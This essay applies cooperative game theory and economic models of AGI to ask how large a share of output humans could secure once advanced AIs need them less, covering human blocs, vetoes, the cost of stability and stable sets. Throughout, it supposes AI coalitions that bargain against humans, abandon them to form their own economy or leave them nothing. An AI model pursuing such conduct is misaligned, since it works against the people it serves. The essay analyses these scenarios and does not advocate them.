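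Now suppose that 99 of the 100 people form a union and one stays outside. In this model the union has no power, even though it includes almost everyone. If the outsider gets p, each AI must get at least 1 − p, because the outsider could work with any of them. That leaves at most 99p for the union, or p for each member. The outsider can get no more than 0.501, because everyone else can still make 99.499 without them, so each member can get no more than 0.501 either.

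If the last person joins, the AIs have nobody else to turn to, so people can get anything from 49.9 to 100. D'Aspremont and Gabszewicz prove more generally that when neither side is fully organized, no stable division leaves every bloc member at least as well off as outsiders of the same kind and some members better off.

This probably exaggerates how fragile a union is. The core's conditions apply to each possible departure separately, so every AI can threaten to leave and work with the same outsider. But one outsider cannot work with 100 AIs at once, and most of them would be foolish to rely on working with it.

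A more ordinary problem is that people could gain by staying outside a human bloc. D'Aspremont and Gabszewicz also study a group of sellers who agree to keep their price high while outsiders sell as much as they like at that price. In their example, with ten identical sellers, each earns 0.125 under competition and 0.167 if all ten join the cartel. But a seller who leaves while the other nine continue earns 0.197. The only stable cartels in this example have three members, and with many sellers those members earn barely more than under competition. Billions of people would face the same temptation, so a human bloc would probably need something like a government to enforce membership.

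### Vetoes

Humans could get some power from a right or ability to stop a project, even if they did none of the work. In a game where a coalition gets either the whole prize or nothing, a stable division can give humans as much as the whole prize if they have a veto, but nothing if they do not.

The core consists of every division that gives the whole prize to players with vetoes. Any coalition that leaves out one of these players wins nothing, and the members of any coalition that includes them all already have the whole prize, so no coalition can gain by leaving. If humans have the only veto, they must get everything. If humans and three AIs each have a veto, humans can get anything from nothing to the whole prize.

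People who have no veto individually can gain one by acting together. In the example with one AI and two interchangeable people, the AI needs only one of them, so they can block it only if both refuse.

A bloc can sometimes win outright. Serrano describes a parliament in which a large party has 35 seats, five small parties have 13 each, and a majority decides how to divide a prize. Nobody has a veto, so the core is empty. If the five small parties voted together, they would have 65 seats and could take the whole prize without the large party. If an AI held the 35 seats and five groups of people held the others, the groups could form a bloc and turn an empty core into one that gave humans everything.

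### When forming a bloc hurts its members

People who are already in a strong position may lose by forming a bloc, because doing so can lower the least that its members get. Suppose there are two AIs and three groups of people. Each group can make 10 by working with an AI, and each AI has room for two groups. The AIs have room for four groups but there are only three, so people are scarce. If the groups bargain separately, the only stable division gives each group 10 and the AIs nothing.

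If the three groups form a bloc, the bloc can make 20 with either AI and 30 with both. Each AI can then keep up to 10, so any total from 10 to 30 for the people is stable. For example, suppose each AI gets 5 and the groups split 20 equally. Without the bloc, one AI and two of the groups would have about 18.3 between them and could leave to make 20. With the bloc, all three groups would have to leave together, and they and one AI already have 25, more than the 20 they could make on their own. By promising to stay together, the people give up the threat to leave in pairs with one AI, which had kept the AIs' shares at zero.

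Cave credits the first examples of this kind to Aumann's *Disadvantageous monopolies* (1973). Aumann studied markets in which one very large trader holds all of one good and a vast number of small traders hold another. Benyamin Shitovitz had asked whether the core always leaves such a monopolist at least as well off as the worst competitive outcome. *Antitrust in the Edgeworth Box* (Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Aumann gave three examples in which it does not.

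*Atoms Revisited* describes an interpretation by Jean Gabszewicz and Jacques Drèze (1971) in which a monopolist represents a syndicate of many small traders who have handed their decisions to a common representative. Under this interpretation, Aumann's examples show that the members of a syndicate can do worse than they would have done as competitors.

Aumann took the examples partly as a reason to doubt the core. A monopolist in an ordinary market names a price, and the small traders must accept it or go without, but the core doesn't model this step. In a model by Busetto and colleagues that does, the monopolist chooses how much to sell, the small traders take the resulting price as given, and the monopolist never does worse than under competition. On this view, a human bloc would be safer if it could set terms that the AIs had to take or leave.

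The core can also give a monopolist too much. *Monopoly in Bilateral Exchange* (Busetto, Codognato and colleagues, 2025) shows that for any outcome in which the monopolist sets the quantity, the core contains another that is better for the monopolist and no better for the small traders. So the core can include outcomes worse for the monopolist than competition and outcomes better for it than ordinary monopoly.

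Aumann's problem also disappears under some conditions. *Advantageous monopolies* (1977) considers markets with one large trader and one type of small trader. For any core allocation that treats the small traders equally, some competitive outcome is no better for the large trader. The same holds if all the small traders have the same homogeneous preferences, which means roughly that scaling up two bundles of goods in the same proportion never changes which one they prefer. These conditions are fairly special, and the paper includes an example in which the result fails without them.

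Cave shows that forming a bloc can hurt its members under other theories of bargaining as well. Suppose two groups of people and an AI can make 90 together, and each of the three has a veto. John Nash's bargaining solution maximizes the product of the players' gains, so each gets 30 and the people get 60 in total. If the two groups merge, only two players remain and each gets 45, so the people lose 15 by giving up one of their two vetoes. Cave proves that any bloc of at least two players that does not include everyone loses in this way when payoff is transferable, everyone must agree, and failure leaves each player with a fixed amount.

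The core doesn't reflect this loss, because humans can get anything from 0 to 90 both before and after the merger. Whether people should bargain as one therefore depends partly on how easily others can replace them. Two people who can do the same job have no power until they combine, but combining may weaken two people who are each indispensable.

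## How much would humans add to an economy run by advanced AIs?

However people organize, no stable division can give them more than the output that would be lost if every human stopped contributing. In the games so far, we invented this ceiling. In a real economy, it depends on which jobs AIs would still leave to people and how much output would fall if the AIs had to do those jobs too.

### When compute can do every job

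In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to do every kind of useful work with computing power. Some work may need a lot of it, but none needs an infinite amount. The supply of computing power is limited at any moment but keeps growing.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, does too. His examples include producing food and energy, science, logistics and national security. He calls other work supplementary, meaning the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its value stays limited. He suggests that arts and crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics are supplementary.

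He proves that AIs eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them. If AIs left one bottleneck job entirely to people, the amount of that work would stay fixed while growing compute expanded the rest of the economy, so the value of an extra unit of the work would keep rising. At some point that unit would be worth more than the compute needed to do it, and AIs would start doing the job too.

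People and compute make each other more valuable before that point, but afterwards their contributions just add up. For example, suppose an economy needs paperwork and repairs, and its output is the square root of the product of the two amounts. It has 100 people, who can each do one unit of either job, and 10,000 units of compute. Compute can also do either job, with one unit needed for each unit of paperwork and four for each unit of repairs.

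| What AIs can do | Total output | Output of AIs alone | Ceiling for humans | Total wages in a competitive market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither job | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Paperwork only | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Both jobs | 2,600 | 2,500 | 100 | 100 |

When AIs can do only the paperwork, they make nothing without people, so the ceiling is the whole output. If they can also do the repairs, they can make 2,500 units of output alone. Each person who does a unit of repairs then frees four units of compute, and each of those adds a quarter of a unit of output. Each person therefore adds 1 unit, and all 100 people add 100.

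When all work is a bottleneck, Restrepo's general formula for output is

output = c × (Q + E),

where Q is the amount of compute, E is the amount of compute that could replace all human work, and c is the output from each unit of compute. In the example, c is ¼, Q is 10,000 and E is 400. To derive the formula, Restrepo converts each person's work into the compute it saves, which gives the economy a single pool of resources, Q + E. He assumes that doubling all the work doubles output, so output is proportional to the size of the pool. People add the most by doing the job that saves the most compute.

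AIs alone would make c × Q, so the ceiling is c × E. People also earn this amount in a competitive market, where pay equals what each worker adds. If compute in the example rises from 10,000 units to a million, total output rises to 250,100, but people still add only 100, so their share falls from about 3.8% to 0.04%. Similarly, labour's share of income in Restrepo's model tends to zero while wages stay positive. People who own some of the compute also receive income from it, but that is separate from what their work adds.

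Supplementary work does not solve this problem. AIs may leave some of it to people permanently, but only because it pays less than the compute needed to replace them would cost. If the pay rose above that cost, AIs would take over the work.

Restrepo also proves that total wages never fall below what they were before AGI, which is 50 in our example, because people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. The argument requires that compute and human skill are the only scarce resources. If land or energy is also scarce, the zone has to compete with the AI economy for it.

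The most questionable assumption is that enough compute can replace any kind of work. Restrepo applies it even to therapy, where he imagines an AI that is always available, knows the patient perfectly and never gets tired. If only people could do some bottleneck job, the economy would stay in the second row of the table, where the ceiling on what humans add is the economy's entire output.

### What happens to wages on the way

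*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) ranks tasks by complexity and assumes that machines do every task below a threshold that rises over time. Automation pushes wages down by making labour less scarce, while capital accumulation pushes them up by making the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages depend on which happens faster. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, machines eventually do all of them and wages collapse. If there is no limit and enough tasks are very hard, wages may rise forever.

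Wages can also collapse before machines can do everything. In one of Korinek and Suh's simulations, a burst of automation makes labour abundant, although many hard tasks remain. Wages later recover as capital catches up.

The wage collapse that Korinek and Suh predict is consistent with Restrepo's result that total wages never fall below their level before AGI, because the two results compare different points in time. In the example with paperwork and repairs, total wages fall from 500 to 100 when AIs learn to do repairs, but 100 is still twice the 50 that people earned without any AI. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, a machine does the same amount of work as a person in any task it can do, so the wage after full automation is the same as it would have been without machines.

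Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society may reserve for people even when machines could do them. Enough of these jobs could keep wages growing. But they would not necessarily raise the ceiling, because AIs that left to form their own economy would not need to reserve any jobs for people.

### The ceiling as a share of the economy

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a formula for the most that humans can get from an AI that doesn't care about them. In the model, humans get a share x of one unit of resources, and the AI uses the rest for its own goal. The AI works at full productivity if x is large enough to sustain human labour, institutions and infrastructure, and at a fraction θ of full productivity otherwise. θ measures the AI's independence from humans, from 0 if it can do nothing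 without them to 1 if it doesn't need them.

Write κ for what the AI could make with all the resources at full productivity. If it cooperates with humans, it makes κ(1 − x). If it keeps everything and does without them, it makes κθ. It therefore gains from cooperating only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

The ceiling on the humans' share is again 1 − θ. Measured in the AI's output, the whole group can make κ and the AI alone can make θκ, so humans add (1 − θ)κ, which is a fraction 1 − θ of the total. If humans receive exactly this share, the AI is indifferent between cooperating and working alone, so the division is still in the core. The share doesn't depend on the AI's capability, κ, so an AI that is a thousand times more capable but just as dependent on humans would be willing to give them the same share.

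Mohseni also asks whether humans would be better off than they were before AI. Let x_h be the share that leaves them exactly as well off as before. Because AI makes resources more productive in human hands, x_h is less than 1. By his Theorem 1(i), some division leaves both sides better off if and only if 1 − θ exceeds both x_h and the minimum share that keeps humans working. For example, if resources become three times as productive in human hands, x_h is one-third in the version of the model he uses for calculations. Both sides can then gain only if the AI's independence, θ, is below two-thirds.

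Even if such a division exists, humans may not get it. Mohseni tried 16,384 combinations of assumptions. Both sides could have gained in 62.3% of them, but the bargain left both better off in only 36.8%. In the other cases where both could have gained, the AI bargained too strongly. These percentages depend on the ranges he chose for the assumptions and are not probabilities.

If two or more AIs compete to work with humans, they raise the human share up to 1 − θ. Mohseni assumes that humans can work with only one AI. The winner makes κ(1 − x) and a loser, working without humans, makes κθ, so each AI keeps raising its offer until the two amounts are equal. Humans then receive everything their cooperation adds, and the winner makes no more than a loser. Mohseni adds that AIs may bargain as a single party if they are copies of one model or are run by one developer, in which case this competition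 would not happen.

Competition among humans, by contrast, reduces what they get, as it did for the two interchangeable people who could each do an AI's job. In Mohseni's version, the AI buys from whichever of several identical groups asks for the least. Each group therefore gets only its fallback, meaning what it would get without an agreement, however much the AI needs what they supply.

Workers in Restrepo's model also compete with one another, but they do better than the groups in Mohseni's example. Restrepo's AI economy can use every extra worker, because each one saves some compute, whereas Mohseni's AI needs only one of the groups. Interchangeable people can therefore still earn a wage, as long as the economy has a use for all of them.

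People who control something the AI can't get elsewhere are in a much stronger position. In one of Mohseni's calculations, 5% of the population controls what the AI depends on, such as computing and its supply chain. This group stays better off than before AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about anyone. Everyone else is already worse off at 0.5, unless the AI cares about them a lot. The gap arises because Mohseni assumes that the rest of the population bargains less effectively and has more to lose if bargaining fails.

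### Why AIs might still leave work to people

Even if an AI were better than people at everything, it might still make sense for people to do some of the work. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argues this from comparative advantage, which depends on what else a worker could be doing. He accepts that AI may one day be better at every task, but points out that compute will always be limited.

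In Smith's example, an AI using a given amount of compute can produce $1,000 of value in an hour as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer. A human doctor produces $200 in the same hour. Total output is still highest when the AI does the engineering and the human sees the patient, because together they produce $2,200, while the AI alone would produce $2,000.

Comparative advantage shows that humans add something, but not how much. In this example, the ceiling is the $200 the doctor adds. Mohseni replies to Smith that humans are better off than before AI only if what they add is worth more than the share they need.

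Smith and Restrepo both value a person's work by the compute it saves. They disagree mainly about what compute will be worth. Smith expects its value to rise without limit, because a richer society will spend more on the best uses of AI, so diverting AI to lesser uses would mean giving up more. In Restrepo's basic model, the value of a unit of compute settles at a constant, c, as compute becomes abundant, so wages stop rising.

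Restrepo's model of an economy in which AIs also do science gives Smith some support. In the model, discoveries make both compute and people more productive. Suppose compute grows by 10% a year and this improves technology by 10% a year. Output then grows by about 20% a year. If wages still equal what each worker adds, they grow by 10% a year, even as labour's share of output tends to zero.

Smith makes an exception for resources that both people and AIs need. Horses still had a comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but their numbers fell sharply because the land and human effort they required had become more valuable elsewhere. If energy were the only constraint on making more compute, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until people couldn't afford food. Smith doubts that it is the only constraint, since the cost of a chip factory has doubled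 about every four years while energy prices have changed little. But when he reposted the essay two years later, he described it as an argument for some limit on data centres, so that AI never takes too much of the land and energy that people need.

### Checking what AIs do

Another reason to expect a high ceiling is that somebody has to check the AIs' work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as compute makes it cheaper to automate work, the scarce resource will be people's capacity to verify the results and take responsibility for them, because checking takes human time and experience. They reply directly to Restrepo that humans will be missed, since even if AIs did 99% of the work, the remaining 1% of essential human oversight would hold the economy back.

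If they are right, the economy resembles the one in which only people can do repairs. AIs alone would make very little of value, so humans could claim a large share. In Restrepo's model, verification would instead be one more job that AIs could do with enough compute.

Catalini and colleagues argue that using AIs to check other AIs gives false confidence, because they share the same blind spots. The argument seems most convincing for AIs trained on similar data in similar ways. It is less clear that it holds for AIs with very different training, or for work that is easy to test, such as checking whether a machine runs.

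They also expect people to become worse at verification. Junior workers become experts by doing routine work, so automating that work leaves fewer future experts. Existing experts also turn their knowledge into training data for the systems that replace them. Both trends would lower the ceiling if AIs learned to do the checking, but a shortage of experts could also raise what the remaining ones can demand.

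A more basic difficulty is that the value of verification depends on whose goals the work serves. Catalini and colleagues are concerned with AI output that scores well on some measure but isn't what people wanted. A coalition of AIs that left would work for itself, so it wouldn't need people to confirm that its output was what they wanted. It might still want to check its own work, but people would have no special authority over what counted as success. Human verification might therefore add almost nothing to an economy that serves AIs, even if it is essential to one that serves people.

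### When humans and AIs might not trade at all

A breakdown in trade might also keep humans from getting the value they add. In *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) model agents that spend a fixed supply of money on their own products or on one another's. Each agent chooses what fraction to spend on each seller to get the most value per period in the long run. An agent can reuse the money it spends on others only if that money eventually comes back.

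Cai and colleagues find that, with two agents, neither buys from the other unless each gets at least twice as much value per dollar from the other's products as from its own. Suppose a human and an AI each get 10 units of value per dollar from their own products and 15 from the other's. If each starts with half of one dollar and buys only from itself, each gets 5 per period. If they spend everything on each other, each still holds half the money on average and gets 7.5. But if one switches to buying only from itself while the other keeps buying from it, it ends up with the whole dollar and gets 10. Neither can rely on the other to keep buying, so in equilibrium they don't trade.

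The result would be different under the core, which assumes that players can make binding agreements. The human and the AI would agree to keep buying from each other, and both would be better off. The requirement that trade double the value of a dollar therefore arises partly because the two can't enforce such an agreement, a problem that a reliable contract could solve.

Another of their results concerns two powerful AIs and two less capable humans. If every buyer gets more value per dollar from either AI than from either human, the two groups never buy from each other in equilibrium. The AIs have no reason to buy from humans, so humans would never earn back any money they spent on the AIs' products. Humans get only what they can make for themselves, which is the floor. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) describes a similar game in which two humans buy only from each other,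 even though the AI offers a better immediate reward.

Assuming that AIs always offer better value per dollar rules out comparative advantage. In an ordinary market, humans who couldn't sell anything would lower their prices until some of their work was better value than the AIs'. Cai and colleagues hold the value of a dollar's purchase fixed and don't distinguish between types of product. Their result therefore applies more to economies where human prices can't adjust, or where people can't live on the lower prices, than to AI in general.

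### A small share of a much larger economy

If humans get 0.1% of an economy 1,000 times the size of today's, they get as much as today's entire output. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) gives 18% a year as the long-run growth rate in Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario. At that rate, an economy would become 1,000 times larger in about 42 years. A ceiling that is a tiny share of output could therefore still allow people to live well.

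We can use Mohseni's model to calculate how much the productivity of resources in human hands would have to rise for the ceiling to match people's position before AI. In the version he uses for calculations, doubling this productivity halves the share that people need.

| Independence of the AI, θ | Most humans can get by exchange | Increase in productivity needed to match life before AI |
|---|---|---|
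| 0.5 | 50% | 2 times |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10 times |
| 0.999 | 0.1% | 1,000 times |
| 1 | 0% | No increase is enough |

Growth helps humans only if it increases what they can get, not just the total. In the example with paperwork and repairs, people add 100 whether there are 10,000 units of compute or a million, so they get nothing extra from the larger economy. If science also makes people more productive, the amount they get can rise while their share of the total falls.

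Total output can also be high even when things people need are scarce. An economy might grow 1,000 times larger mostly by producing more computation, without making land or food 1,000 times more abundant. Mohseni points out that technology can only reduce how much land, food and energy people need up to a point. If these resources became expensive, an income equal to today's whole output might buy much less than people buy now.

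### How much AIs need people now

Restrepo observes that the economy would collapse today if half of us stopped working. AIs still depend on people to build and run chip factories, power stations and data centres, so θ for the whole world is probably close to zero and the human ceiling is probably close to everything. A company may already be able to do without many of its workers, but doing without all humans at once is much harder.

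The available measurements are mostly of this smaller kind. Catalini and colleagues cite the Iceberg Index (Chopra et al., 2025), which finds that the skills AI shares with workers account for 11.7% of the value of US wages. Skills where AI adoption has been observed account for only 2.2%. The 11.7% figure measures overlap in skills, not jobs lost, and neither figure measures what would happen if people stopped working altogether.

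The signs of replacement are clearer among young workers. Catalini and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI mostly did the work, while employment was stable or growing where it mostly assisted people. Junior employees in some occupations therefore seem to be losing bargaining power well before humanity as a whole does.

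Restrepo's figures for computing power also suggest that labour's share might not become negligible immediately. He cites a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could perform about 10²¹ operations a second, and estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for a human brain. Eight billion brains would have 80,000 to 8 million times the computing power of those machines. If replacing human work took as much compute as a brain uses, the machines' computing power would have to double 23 to 30 times from its 2023 level before Restrepo's formula capped labour's share of income at 1%.

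But an AI may need far less compute than a brain to do a particular job, just as a calculator does for arithmetic. The ceiling would then fall much sooner. It also matters which jobs AIs learn last. Mohseni recommends monitoring how much AIs still depend on humans for labour, chips and power, because even a very capable AI has to share with people while it needs them to keep its data centres running.

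## If the AIs cannot agree among themselves, do humans gain?

As AIs come to need people less, the largest share humans can get falls. Whether humans gain from disagreement among the AIs depends on which coalitions have a use for them. In the game where any two players could make 60, competition protected humans because each AI wanted them as a partner. But if humans are useful only to a coalition of all the AIs, disagreement hurts them, because gains that might have gone to humans must go towards keeping the AIs together.

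### The AIs' claims come first

In the earlier example, three AIs make nothing alone, 80 in any pair and 100 all together, but a stable division would need 120. Suppose a human bloc also makes nothing alone and adds nothing to one or two AIs, but adds m to all three. The three AIs make 100 without the humans and 100 + m with them, so the humans can get at most m in any stable division.

*The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* (Bachrach, Elkind and colleagues, 2009) examines how an outside party, perhaps a government, could hold an unstable group together by offering its members a bonus only if nobody leaves. The smallest bonus that works is called the cost of stability, and for the three AIs it is 20.

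When humans join the AIs, there may be no outsider to pay this bonus, so it has to come out of what the humans add. Write C for the AIs' cost of stability. In any core allocation of the whole group, every coalition of AIs must receive at least its worth, and the smallest total that achieves this is v(A) + C. Humans get whatever the AIs do not:

x(H) = v(N) − x(A) ≤ v(N) − v(A) − C.

In words, humans get at most their ceiling minus the AIs' cost of stability.

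If m is 25, the whole group makes 125. A stable division must give the AIs at least 120, so humans can get anything from 0 to 5. If m is 4, the whole group makes only 104 and the core is still empty. A stable division can give humans something only if they add more than 20.

Humans would have better prospects here if the AIs agreed among themselves. If the three AIs bargained as one player, any human share from 0 to 25 would be stable when m is 25, and any share from 0 to 4 when m is 4. The AIs might still offer humans nothing, but they could give them as much as the maximum share without the coalition breaking up.

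The cost of stability can be large compared with what the AIs make. Suppose 101 AIs compete for a prize and any 51 of them can take it. By Bachrach and colleagues' formula, the cost of stability is 101/51 − 1, or about 98% of the prize. Humans would have to nearly double the prize before a stable division could give them any of it.

If the AIs are interchangeable and separate groups never lose by merging, the cost cannot exceed v(A), because paying each AI twice its equal share is always enough. For example, if a group has at least a third of the AIs but less than half, the remaining AIs could form a second group of the same size, so neither group can make more than half of v(A). At double pay, the first group would receive at least two-thirds of v(A), which is more than it could make on its own. The same reasoning works for groups of other sizes.

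AIs with different roles can be harder to satisfy. The smallest case of one construction in the paper has seven players and seven trios, any one of which could take the prize. Any two trios share a member, so two can never win at once. If the prize is 100, giving every trio at least 100 takes 700/3, or about 233, because each player belongs to three trios. Seven AIs in this position would have a cost of stability of about 133, more than the prize itself.

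### When no division is stable

Serrano describes an empty core as a situation of strong instability, but this leaves open what the players will do. They might split into separate coalitions instead of working as a single group. In the 1970s, Robert Aumann and Jacques Drèze developed a version of the theory for this case, in which each coalition divides only what it makes itself. Bachrach and colleagues use the same idea and count such an outcome as stable if no new coalition could give all its members more.

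AIs do better apart when they get in one another's way. Suppose two AIs can make 60 each alone but only 100 together, and humans add 5 to either AI if they work with it alone. In the stable outcome, the AIs work apart and one of them works with humans. Humans get the full 5, because if the AI working with them gave them less, the other could offer them more. If humans instead added their 5 only to a team of both AIs, the AIs would still work apart and humans would get nothing.

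Separating doesn't help the three AIs that can make 80 in pairs. The pairs' claims still add up to 120, and if two AIs leave, the four players make only 80 in total. *Stable partitions in coalitional games* covers a different kind of stability, which depends on whether players could raise their combined worth by regrouping. The three AIs and the humans are stable in this sense if they stay together, because merging never lowers their combined worth, but they still have the problem of how to divide it.

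If two AIs leave anyway, the three AIs may keep outbidding one another for partners, as before. Humans can't join the bidding, because one AI and the humans produce nothing together. The humans get their floor, here zero, whichever pair of AIs is ahead.

Another approach is to look for the divisions that coalitions have the least reason to leave. The least core contains the divisions that minimize the largest shortfall between what any coalition's members get and what they could make together on their own. Nobody gets less than they could make alone.

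Suppose m is 4, humans get h and the AIs split the rest equally. Each pair then receives two-thirds of 104 − h, which falls short of 80 by

80 − ⅔(104 − h) = 10⅔ + ⅔h.

Giving humans anything increases this shortfall, and so does dividing the AIs' share unequally, because some pair then gets less. The least core therefore gives humans 0 and each AI 34⅔, which still leaves every pair about 10.7 short of what it could take by leaving.

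The nucleolus, which goes on to satisfy the next most dissatisfied coalitions, must choose the same division, because the least core contains no other. For larger values of m it does eventually give humans something:

| What humans add, m | Stable human shares | Human share in the nucleolus | Shortfall of each pair of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0 | 13.3 |
| 4 | None | 0 | 10.7 |
| 10 | None | 0 | 6.7 |
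| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 0 to 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 40 | 0 to 20 | 8 | 0 |

The AIs get all of the first 20 units that humans add. If the AIs bargained as one, the nucleolus would give humans half of what they add, or 12.5 when m is 25.

The least core does not explain why a pair of AIs would stay when it could gain 10.7 by leaving. It is more convincing if leaving carries a large penalty, for instance because the pair would have to rebuild shared systems. If m is 4 and the penalty is 12 for any coalition, the AIs will tolerate divisions that give humans up to 2. If the penalty is less than about 10.7, no division lasts.

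The AIs might also be wrong about which coalitions could succeed. Harris and colleagues give an example in which a few such errors change the result. Among twenty AIs, a particular group of ten can take a prize, and no coalition can win without all ten of them, so an agreement among the ten to share it is stable. Now suppose everyone believes that the other ten could take it too. They have misjudged only about one coalition in a thousand, but the core of the game they think they are playing is empty, and the largest shortfall is at least half the prize however the prize is divided.

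### Standards of behaviour

An older theory, from 1944, looks for a stable set of divisions instead of a single one. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, say that one division dominates another if all the members of some coalition get more in it and the coalition can secure those shares by itself. A set of divisions is a solution, which game theorists now call a stable set, if it meets two conditions:

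- No division in the set dominates another division in the set.
- For every division outside the set, some division in the set dominates it.

A coalition may still be able to block a division in a stable set, but only by moving to a division outside the set, which is itself dominated by some division in the set. Von Neumann and Morgenstern interpret a stable set as an accepted "standard of behavior" that rules out some divisions and leaves the players to bargain over the others. They could not prove that every game has a stable set, and in 1968 William Lucas published a ten-player game that has none.

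Suppose AI 1, AI 2 and the human bloc compete for a prize of 100, and any two of them can take it together. One stable set consists of the three divisions in which two players get 50 each and the third gets nothing. In this set, humans get half the prize if they are in the winning pair and nothing if they are not, and the theory does not predict which pair will form.

In other stable sets, which game theorists call discriminatory, one player always gets the same amount. If that player is the humans and the amount is c, the set contains every division that gives humans c, however the two AIs split the rest. We can check the two conditions with c = 20, which leaves 80 for the AIs.

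Between any two divisions in this set, one AI gains exactly what the other loses and the humans get the same, so no two parties both gain by switching. If a division outside the set gives humans 30, the AIs have 70 between them, and both can do better by moving to a division in the set. If a division gives humans only 10, the AIs have 90 between them, so at least one has no more than 45. That AI can form a coalition with the humans, give them 20 and keep 80.

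The same reasoning works for every c that is at least zero and less than 50. It fails at 50 because the AIs can take 50 each and leave humans nothing. Neither AI would then gain by switching to humans, who would want 50 of the 100.

The worths of the coalitions do not determine c. Von Neumann and Morgenstern attribute the choice between stable sets to social convention, and accept that the same physical conditions can support several orders of society. In this example, the AIs might allow humans a fixed amount of 40, 20 or nothing, and bargain among themselves over the rest. If humans needed 12 to keep everyone alive, their survival would depend on a convention that could change even if everyone's abilities stayed the same.

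Some standards are easier to break than others. The economist William Vickrey asked in the early 1950s whether players who depart from a standard end up worse off once the others restore it. Suppose c is 20 and the prize is divided 60 to AI 1, 20 to AI 2 and 20 to the humans. AI 2 and the humans break the standard by taking 50 each. AI 1, which now has nothing, can offer to restore the standard by taking 15 and giving 65 to AI 2 and 20 to the humans. AI 2 accepts and ends up with 65 instead of its original 20, while the humans return to 20. An AI with a small share therefore has a reason to break the standard, and humans lose nothing by helping.

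The standard of equal pairs is harder to break in this way. Suppose the AIs have 50 each, and AI 2 leaves AI 1 to pair with the humans, keeping 70 and giving them 30. AI 1 can then offer the humans 50, which leaves AI 2 with nothing. If AI 2 expects this, it will probably stay with AI 1, so the more dependable standard can leave humans with nothing.

### What a tolerated outsider must be able to do

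A fixed allowance might look like charity, but in this theory it depends on the humans' value as a partner. Owen (1966), in *Discriminatory Solutions of n-Person Games*, gives exact conditions for a stable set in which two players bargain and all the others get fixed amounts. Measure worths so that each player makes 0 alone and the whole group makes 1. If two AIs do the bargaining and humans get a positive amount c, Owen's conditions are

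v(AI 1, AI 2) ≥ 1 − c,

v(AI 1, H) + v(AI 2, H) > 1 + 2c.

Under the first condition, the AIs can secure their part without humans, so they can prevent humans from getting more than c. The second condition protects humans from getting less than c by requiring that, if the AIs try to cut the allowance, at least one of them can gain by leaving with the humans and giving them c. In the game where any two players can take the whole prize, the second condition is 1 + 1 > 1 + 2c, so c must be less than one half.

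Owen also proves that at most one of the players with fixed amounts can get more than zero. If two AIs bargain while a third AI and the humans are outsiders, the humans get nothing if the third AI receives an allowance. Two separate groups of people could not both receive an allowance either.

Humans who add m only when everyone joins fail the second condition, because they make nothing with either AI. They also have no guaranteed share when all three AIs bargain. Suppose an accepted standard includes a division x that gives humans something. Let y be the division that spreads the humans' share among the AIs, so that every AI gets more than in x. If y is not in the standard, some division z in the standard must dominate it through some coalition. That coalition cannot be the whole group, since y and z have the same total. Humans add nothing to any smaller coalition, so the AIs in it can secure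 their shares in z by themselves. They get more in z than in y, and more in y than in x, so z also dominates x. This is impossible because x and z both belong to the standard, so the standard must also include y, which gives humans nothing.

So y must belong to the standard too. Any standard that includes a division giving these humans something also includes one giving the AIs everything. Humans might still receive a share, for example when m is 25 and the AIs settle on a division that gives the humans 5, but no stable set of this game guarantees humans a share.

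Outsiders can also be tolerated in games with four players. In a constant-sum game, a coalition and everyone outside it always have the same total to share, as in a struggle over a fixed territory. If players can gain anything by cooperating, the core is empty. Yet Owen (1970) notes in *The Four-Person Constant-Sum Games* that every such game with four players has discriminatory solutions. He then studies the case of three interchangeable players and a fourth who gets a constant amount, which could describe three similar AIs and a human bloc.

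### When an AI needs humans as an ally

Humans do much better if they can take an AI's place in a small coalition, as when the human bloc replaced AI 3 in the game where any two players can make 80 and all three can make 100. An AI that gets a poor offer from the other AI can then recruit the humans. Owen (1968), in *n-Person Games with Only 1, n-1, and n-Person Coalitions*, studies the discriminatory solutions of this class of games. The table compares this game with the one in which three AIs can do without humans and m is 4.

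| | Three AIs, and humans who add 4 only to the whole group | Two AIs, and humans who are as useful as a third |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a division that gives humans nothing | A pair of AIs | Only an AI together with humans |
| Human share in the least core | 0 | 33⅓ |
| Fixed human share that a stable set allows | Only 0 | At least 20, but less than 30 |

The core is empty in both games, but only in the second is humans' help needed to block a division that leaves them out. In that game, the least core gives humans more than their ceiling of 20. This is possible because the ceiling applies only to stable divisions, and the game has none. This is the one way an empty core can be better for humans than a core that gives them only small shares, and it requires that at least one AI can use their help against another.

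That help might consist of land, power stations or the legal authority to approve a project, as long as it can replace what another AI would have brought. But it becomes less valuable as the number of AIs grows. Suppose a prize goes to any 51 of 101 players, made up of 100 AIs and one human bloc. A group of 50 AIs needs one more member, and the human bloc would serve as well as another AI. The least core gives every player an equal share, so humans get just under 1% of the prize. If they ask for more, the 50 AIs can recruit any of the other 50 AIs instead.

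## What do humans keep if their property is secure?

Owning land or power stations can make humans useful as allies, but it can also earn them an income when no AI needs an ally. Someone who rents out a field adds to what the economy produces without doing any work. If the AIs leave to form their own economy, they can take only what belongs to them, so they must do without the field. The output they lose as a result counts towards the humans' ceiling.

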